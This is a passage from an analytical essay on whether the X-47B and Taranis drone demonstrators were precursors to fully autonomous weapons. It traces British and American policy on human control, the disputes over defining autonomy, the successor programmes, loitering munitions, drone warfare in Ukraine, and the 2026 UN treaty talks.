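Schmitt discussed the two jets later that year in an article with Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, wrote that neither aircraft was yet designed to attack autonomously, and that Taranis would not engage a target without an operator's approval. They then said it was "not difficult to imagine" how engineers could adjust such technology for fully autonomous targeting. This is very nearly the campaign's position, and it comes from two of the campaign's opponents.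 (It is also two lawyers imagining something, so it shouldn't count for much as engineering evidence.)

Schmitt and Thurnher disagreed with Human Rights Watch about whether fully autonomous weapons should be banned. They argued that the law already bans weapons that nobody can aim at a lawful target, and that even a machine unable to recognise a civilian could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert. If they are right, the case for a ban is weaker, but this doesn't change whether Taranis was a precursor to such weapons.

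### What the governments and BAE intended

There is little public evidence that either government meant to develop these programmes into a fully autonomous weapon. There is more evidence of plans for armed drones. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2011 that the US Navy wanted uncrewed aircraft in a carrier's air wing by 2018 and hoped to start replacing its Super Hornet strike fighters with them from 2025. The Navy's refusal to arm the X-47B therefore did not mean that it might not want armed drones later. But those drones would not have to be fully autonomous, because a human could still choose their targets.

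The ministry listed mainly industrial aims for Taranis. It wanted British firms to learn how to build stealth into an uncrewed aircraft and to show possible foreign partners that they could build an uncrewed combat aircraft.

Officials also made promises about human control. At the unveiling of Taranis in 2010, the UK Ministry of Defence said that trained crews would control any such system "at all times". In March 2011 it wrote that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the command and control of weapons. The US Department of Defense said in a 2011 planning document that humans would keep control of decisions about lethal force "for the foreseeable future".

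Human Rights Watch called statements of this kind "laudable" but said they did not rule out a change of policy. This is correct, since a government that "currently" has no intention can form one later. Schmitt conceded the point in his reply and added that fully autonomous weapons would eventually reach the battlefield. The British promise of 2011 was an especially weak commitment because it appeared in a note that, according to its preface, did not describe a consensus and was meant to stimulate debate.

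On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further human input, even if a person can override it. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, with training and controls that made this possible.

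The directive set rules for designing the controls of autonomous weapons rather than banning them. In talking points that Schmitt quoted, the department said it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons except human-supervised systems to defend crewed vehicles and installations. A long-range combat aircraft would fall outside that exception. Under the directive's definition, the X-47B was not a weapon, and an armed Taranis that still needed the commander's approval would have been "semi-autonomous".

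BAE left the possibility of full autonomy more open. Its chairman, Sir Roger Carr, argued at the World Economic Forum in January 2016 for an "umbilical cord" between human and machine, and said it would be wrong to build machines that decided whom to fight. But The Conversation reported that he also said his job was to build equipment to government specifications. According to Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting*, company executives told journalists at a briefing that year that "the rules of engagement could change", and The Times reported that BAE was proceeding on the basis that Britain might one day require an autonomous strike capability.

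This is the best evidence that anyone connected with Taranis was preparing for such a weapon. It is second-hand, and it describes a company keeping an option open for a customer who had not asked for it. It is still much more informative than the evidence Human Rights Watch had in 2012, which was that an air chief marshal had declined to answer a question.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2016) carried the official response on 10 June, after The Sun, The Times and the Daily Express had reported that the RAF's new drone would be able to attack by itself in case the rules changed. A spokesperson said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing or acquiring them", and that human control of its weapons would be "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability. This time the statement omitted the word "currently". But the spokesperson did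 not address the specific claim that the drone would have the capability, switched off. How much the statement ruled out also depended on what the ministry meant by "fully autonomous".

### Britain's definition of autonomy

In 2011 the Ministry of Defence divided machines into automated and autonomous ones. An automated system follows rules that people have set, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system understands "higher level intent" and chooses how to achieve it. The ministry said that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would have to understand a situation as well as a human does. No uncrewed aircraft in service or development met this definition. The ministry expected companies to describe very complex systems as autonomous, but said that such systems would still be automated as long as they logically followed rules.

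BAE and the Ministry of Defence launched Taranis as a "fully autonomous intelligent system", but eight months later it did not count as autonomous under the official British definition. Within three weeks, Drone Wars UK (2011) objected that many scientists and companies used the word "autonomous" quite differently.

The dispute matters if the commander's approval is removed. An armed Taranis that found a vehicle matching its description and bombed it without asking would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive. Under the British definition it would still be automated, because it would be following rules, and a promise not to develop autonomous weapons would not cover it. The ministry later revised its doctrine, dropping the talk of self-awareness but keeping the requirement to understand intent. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human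 control* called the revised definition "narrow and futuristic" and said it would place no limits on weapons whose computers repeatedly made targeting choices. The paper credited the ministry with acknowledging that other states defined the term differently.

Britain was not alone in using "autonomous" narrowly. In a 2011 speech that Duck of Minerva reproduced, Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reserved the word for weapons that could learn or adapt. He called a sentry gun that fires by itself "automated". But he did not exempt automated weapons from scrutiny, and asked how they would tell civilians from combatants.

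Article 36's criticism is also more justified for some British promises than for others. The 2011 promise concerned weapons operating "without human intervention", so it would have covered a Taranis that bombed without permission, whatever anyone called it. However, the word "currently" limited that promise to the present. The 2016 promise had no time limit but relied on the disputed term, although the accompanying guarantee of human control was broader.

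The vocabulary was also a problem on the American side. A Popular Science article had complained that Human Rights Watch made "fully autonomous" sound simple, and Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) argued that nobody could confidently judge a ban before clarifying "human control" and "autonomy". Both articles pictured the X-47B, which was not choosing targets under any of these definitions. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a parliamentary committee, Watts observed that parties to the debate tend to prefer definitions that serve their interests. This applies to campaigners as well as ministries.

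The Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the later doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and replaced it with a general publication on air power. In November 2021 a defence minister told the House of Lords that Britain did not use lethal systems without "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording is looser than an absolute guarantee, and Human Rights Watch had warned that such promises might be loosened.

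### Did they make such weapons more likely?

This is the hardest claim to test, because nobody can know what would have happened if the Navy and BAE had built something else. Human Rights Watch expected governments to resist giving up technology they had paid for, and the sums were large enough to matter. AIN reported in July 2016 that British government and industry had spent just over £200 million on Taranis and were likely to spend another £40 million. But owners are less attached to a demonstrator they have paid for than to a weapon in service, because they never planned to keep the demonstrator.

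A better argument concerns how armed forces combine machines. Human Rights Watch described how US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the newly armed Predator drone, because the Predator and its Hellfire missile had each passed a legal review. If governments work this way, a self-flying aircraft and a target-finding sensor could become a new kind of weapon without anyone examining the combination. Human Rights Watch therefore asked states to review technologies that might lead to fully autonomous weapons before anyone armed them. If "precursor" means a technology that should prompt such a review, the word suits Taranis very well, and even the X-47B reasonably well.

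The strongest pressure to remove human approval comes from the vulnerability of radio links. An aircraft that needs permission to attack needs a working link, and an enemy is most likely to jam the signal on the deep missions that worried Sharkey. Schmitt and Thurnher gave this vulnerability as one reason to expect the United States to remove humans from lethal decisions, along with the number of people needed to operate remotely controlled drones and the speed of future combat. The Ministry of Defence had noted that more autonomy would provide "back-up options" if a link failed, and that on-board target recognition would reduce the need to transmit in dangerous places.

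An uncrewed combat aircraft can travel and search while out of contact with its pilot and still need human permission to attack. BAE displayed a simulated mission of this kind at the Farnborough air show in July 2016. In the simulation, the aircraft stops communicating, finds some surface-to-air missile sites and compares their positions with data from a radar plane. It then restores contact with the ground station so that the commander can review the target and grant permission. The ministry's lawyers and officials had similarly concluded in 2011 that an armed system would need a two-way link, though perhaps not a continuous one. The scheme works as long as the aircraft can restore contact when it needs permission.

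If an armed drone can't reach its operator for permission to strike, it has to give up the attack, wait, or go ahead without permission. The X-47B's instructions for a lost link covered only landing or ditching safely, and it had no means of attacking. Taranis already carried software that could find a target and fly the attack, so its owners would have had to decide whether to let it complete an attack after losing its link. The Conversation asked whether Taranis would loiter or return to base if its link failed in combat, and what it would do if someone attacked it, and found no clear answer.

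## What became of the two programmes and the aircraft that followed?

The US Navy's work on the X-47B led to a refuelling tanker, and Britain's work on Taranis led to a joint study with France that ended without an aircraft. Because neither government bought an armed aircraft based on its demonstrator, neither had to decide what one would do without its radio link.

### From the X-47B to a tanker

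The Navy did plan an armed aircraft. In June 2011, four months after the X-47B first flew, a senior Pentagon council approved the case for the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike aircraft, or UCLASS. It would look for targets on land and at sea and carry guided bombs that the carriers already stocked. Captain Engdahl's assurances about the X-47B were therefore true, but they applied only to that demonstrator, which the Navy had no need to arm when it intended to arm the next aircraft.

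Nobody could agree on what UCLASS was for. It began in 2006 as a plan for a stealthy bomber that could reach far inland. In December 2012 the council changed the requirements to favour surveillance in places with weak air defences, and the planned load fell from as many as 24 small guided bombs to about 1,000 pounds of weapons. The council reportedly also wanted a drone that could hunt terrorists from the sea, so that the United States would not have to ask other countries for bases. A year later the planned aircraft had grown again and was much larger than the X-47B. The four competing companies objected, partly because the price of each aircraft would rise from $35–50 million to $100 million.

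Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's director for unmanned warfare, attributed the December 2012 cut to "fiscal realities", although its timing, a month after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, might suggest that the campaign influenced it. Congress was pressing for a more capable aircraft. In February 2014 Representative Randy Forbes wrote to the Navy Secretary to ask for one that could survive in defended airspace and carry a more useful load.

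Navy officials also suggested filling UCLASS with air-to-air missiles. The crew of another aircraft would find and track the enemy with their own sensors, then direct the drone to shoot. This would have made UCLASS a weapon, which the X-47B never was, but one with very little targeting autonomy.

In early February 2016, news reports said the Pentagon was turning most of the UCLASS effort into a tanker. The Navy's Super Hornet fighters were spending 20 to 30 per cent of their missions refuelling other aircraft, and a drone could take over that job. The change also freed money for more Super Hornets and for the stealthy F-35C. The Pentagon put off any strike role to a possible later version and relaxed the stealth requirement. The reported reasons for the change were cost, stealth and the long argument over the mission, none of which involved the campaign against autonomous weapons.

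Northrop Grumman withdrew from the tanker competition in October 2017. Its chief executive, Wes Bush, indicated to investors that the company could not do the work on the Navy's terms. The new requirement also suited a conventional aircraft with a tail better than the X-47B, which Northrop had shaped with stealth in mind. Boeing won in August 2018 with the MQ-25 Stingray, and the Navy ordered the first four for $805 million.

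In June 2021 Boeing's test aircraft passed fuel to a Super Hornet, the first time an uncrewed aircraft had refuelled another aircraft. The first flight of the version meant for service has since slipped from 2025 into 2026. At a trade show in 2024 Boeing displayed a model of the MQ-25 with anti-ship missiles under its wings. Singer had expected jobs such as refuelling to lead to attack, but so far the Navy is buying the MQ-25 only as a tanker.

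### Taranis and the French study

Taranis also had an intended successor. In 2014 Britain and France agreed to spend £120 million on a two-year study of a joint uncrewed combat aircraft, which would draw on both Taranis and Neuron. Two years later they announced a further stage, worth more than £1.5 billion, to build full-scale prototypes.

Britain and France never built the large stealthy drones they had planned. In July 2017 France agreed to develop a new fighter with Germany, and a year later Britain unveiled Tempest, a fighter it is now developing with Italy and Japan. Most likely, each government wanted a new crewed fighter more than a drone and could not afford both. Britain's vote to leave the European Union in June 2016 probably also hurt the project. As with UCLASS, there is little sign that campaigners decided the outcome.

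Britain's next attempt was a smaller jet drone, Mosquito, meant to accompany fighters. The Ministry of Defence gave a team in Belfast £30 million to build it in January 2021, but cancelled it in June 2022, before it had flown, saying that smaller and cheaper drones looked like better value. In May 2025, nearly two decades after the launch of Taranis as a "fully autonomous" stealth jet, the RAF introduced one of these smaller drones, StormShroud. It is an unarmed, propeller-driven aircraft that jams enemy radars so that crewed fighters can get past them.

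### Uncrewed jets that fire missiles

Other countries have built jets much closer to what campaigners feared in 2012. Most are *collaborative combat aircraft*, which fly uncrewed alongside crewed fighters and take orders from people in those fighters or nearby.

Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat with the Royal Australian Air Force. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat shot down a jet-powered target drone with a real missile over Woomera, the range where Taranis had flown its simulated attacks. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar plane, took charge of the Ghost Bat in flight. A crewed Super Hornet then found and tracked the target and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat moved into position and fired only after the operator had authorised it.

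The Ghost Bat was armed, as Taranis never was, but it did less of the targeting in this test. Taranis had looked for its own targets, while the crew of a Super Hornet did this for the Ghost Bat.

Turkey's Kızılelma, a jet made by the drone company Baykar, had destroyed a jet-powered target over the Black Sea about a week earlier. It detected the target with its own radar, so it relied less on other aircraft than the Ghost Bat did. The test is good evidence that an uncrewed jet can shoot down another aircraft. But Baykar's publicity concentrated on the radar and the missile, so there is little evidence of what part people played in the decision.

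The US Air Force has two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which first flew in August and October 2025. Air Force officials have said that a human will decide when these aircraft use lethal force. The Navy has also returned to the idea of an armed drone for its carriers, and in 2025 it was paying several companies, including Northrop Grumman, for early designs.

The Air Force chose to make this promise and could later reverse it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that US policy still does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The policy requires "human judgment", but this can mean deciding how, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each shot. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service.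 The deputy defence secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need.

The primer also defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one that engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. This includes a guided missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person. The Ghost Bat's shot clearly fits this definition, although the missile finished the attack by itself.

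### The Harpy and its successors

The Harpy, which *Losing Humanity* listed in the same chapter as the two jets, has never needed a person to approve each target. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the late 1980s and sold it to several countries, including China and India. Before launch, its crew programs it with a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The Harpy flies to the area and circles. If it detects a matching signal, it dives on the radar and explodes, and the crew may not know that the radar exists.

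This makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon by the American definition, and it was one long before the X-47B first flew. 1980s electronics were enough because the Harpy recognises radars by the radio signals they emit, so it doesn't need to tell a tank from a tractor.

The same company's next weapon of this kind, the Harop, gave people more control. It carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can see and choose a target and call off the attack. The camera allows the Harop to attack trucks, guns and people as well as radars. Software has much more difficulty identifying these than radars, so the operator identifies them instead. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

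The first widely reported claim that a drone had hunted people by itself came from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. But it did not establish that any Kargu-2 had been in that mode when it struck, or that one had killed anyone without an operator's decision. The manufacturer said that an operator has to choose the target. The allegation is still only about the weapon's capability, though many headlines reported that the Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously.

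### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced better evidence, because both armies use drones in huge numbers and jam the radio links that control them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones are far from autonomous, and hitting a target with one small drone usually takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack.

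Jamming is worst near the target, so engineers automated the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target through the drone's camera and locks on to it, sometimes from up to a kilometre away. Software then tracks the target's image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. This technique is well documented and no longer rare. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 such guidance kits. These drones are semi-autonomous by the American definition because a person still picks the target.

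Both armies also get round jamming without using autonomy. They fly drones that unreel a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, so the pilot stays in control until impact.

The evidence is weaker for drones that look for targets themselves. The most discussed is Russia's V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence service took apart captured examples and reported in June 2025 that the drone had a camera, a small but powerful computer and software that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. It said the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. The hardware is real and of the kind this would require, but the account comes from Russia's enemy, and examining the components can't establish how often the drone chose its target in combat or how often it chose the wrong one.

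CSIS is inconsistent about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. Its paper first states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, navigates without GPS, identifies a target and decides how to strike it, and that Russia has come closest, with the V2U. Later it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The first statement deserves more weight because it comes with a definition and a complaint about "marketing noise", while the second is part of an argument that the United States should start experimenting at once.

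This doesn't necessarily contradict New Scientist's June 2026 report of a test, since an army can try a weapon in battle without adopting it as standard equipment. In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) similarly reported activists as saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few places but not widely rolled out. Activists have good reason to emphasise such weapons, so their caution makes the claim more believable.

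The decision to attack may also be moving from the aircraft to battle-management software. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS expects software of this type to assign targets and eventually to choose them without a person. It wants the Pentagon to count such software as an autonomous weapon, because what matters is "not the thing that flies".

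The Pentagon has meanwhile decided to buy far more drones. For the 2027 financial year it requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 36 times what the Navy had spent on developing the X-47B by 2015. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement quoted in the article is about fielding many cheap uncrewed machines quickly, and it doesn't specify who will choose their targets. The word "autonomous" is therefore as ambiguous in the command's name as it was in the publicity for Taranis.

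### American policy and the treaty talks

The American rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2012 directive, last reissued in 2023, and ordered a review every year after that. In the week of the deadline, an opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as yet to come. Outsiders can't easily check how the existing rules work in practice, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). States have also discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. About 100 of them entered the final days of its November 2026 conference in Geneva wanting a binding agreement, which the United States,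 Russia and Israel opposed, as Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the last night of talks for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. He wrote that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and that by half past three in the morning it had become "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. On 21 November the states agreed to spend two more years elaborating an "instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Any of the convention's 128 member states can still block the next step. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).
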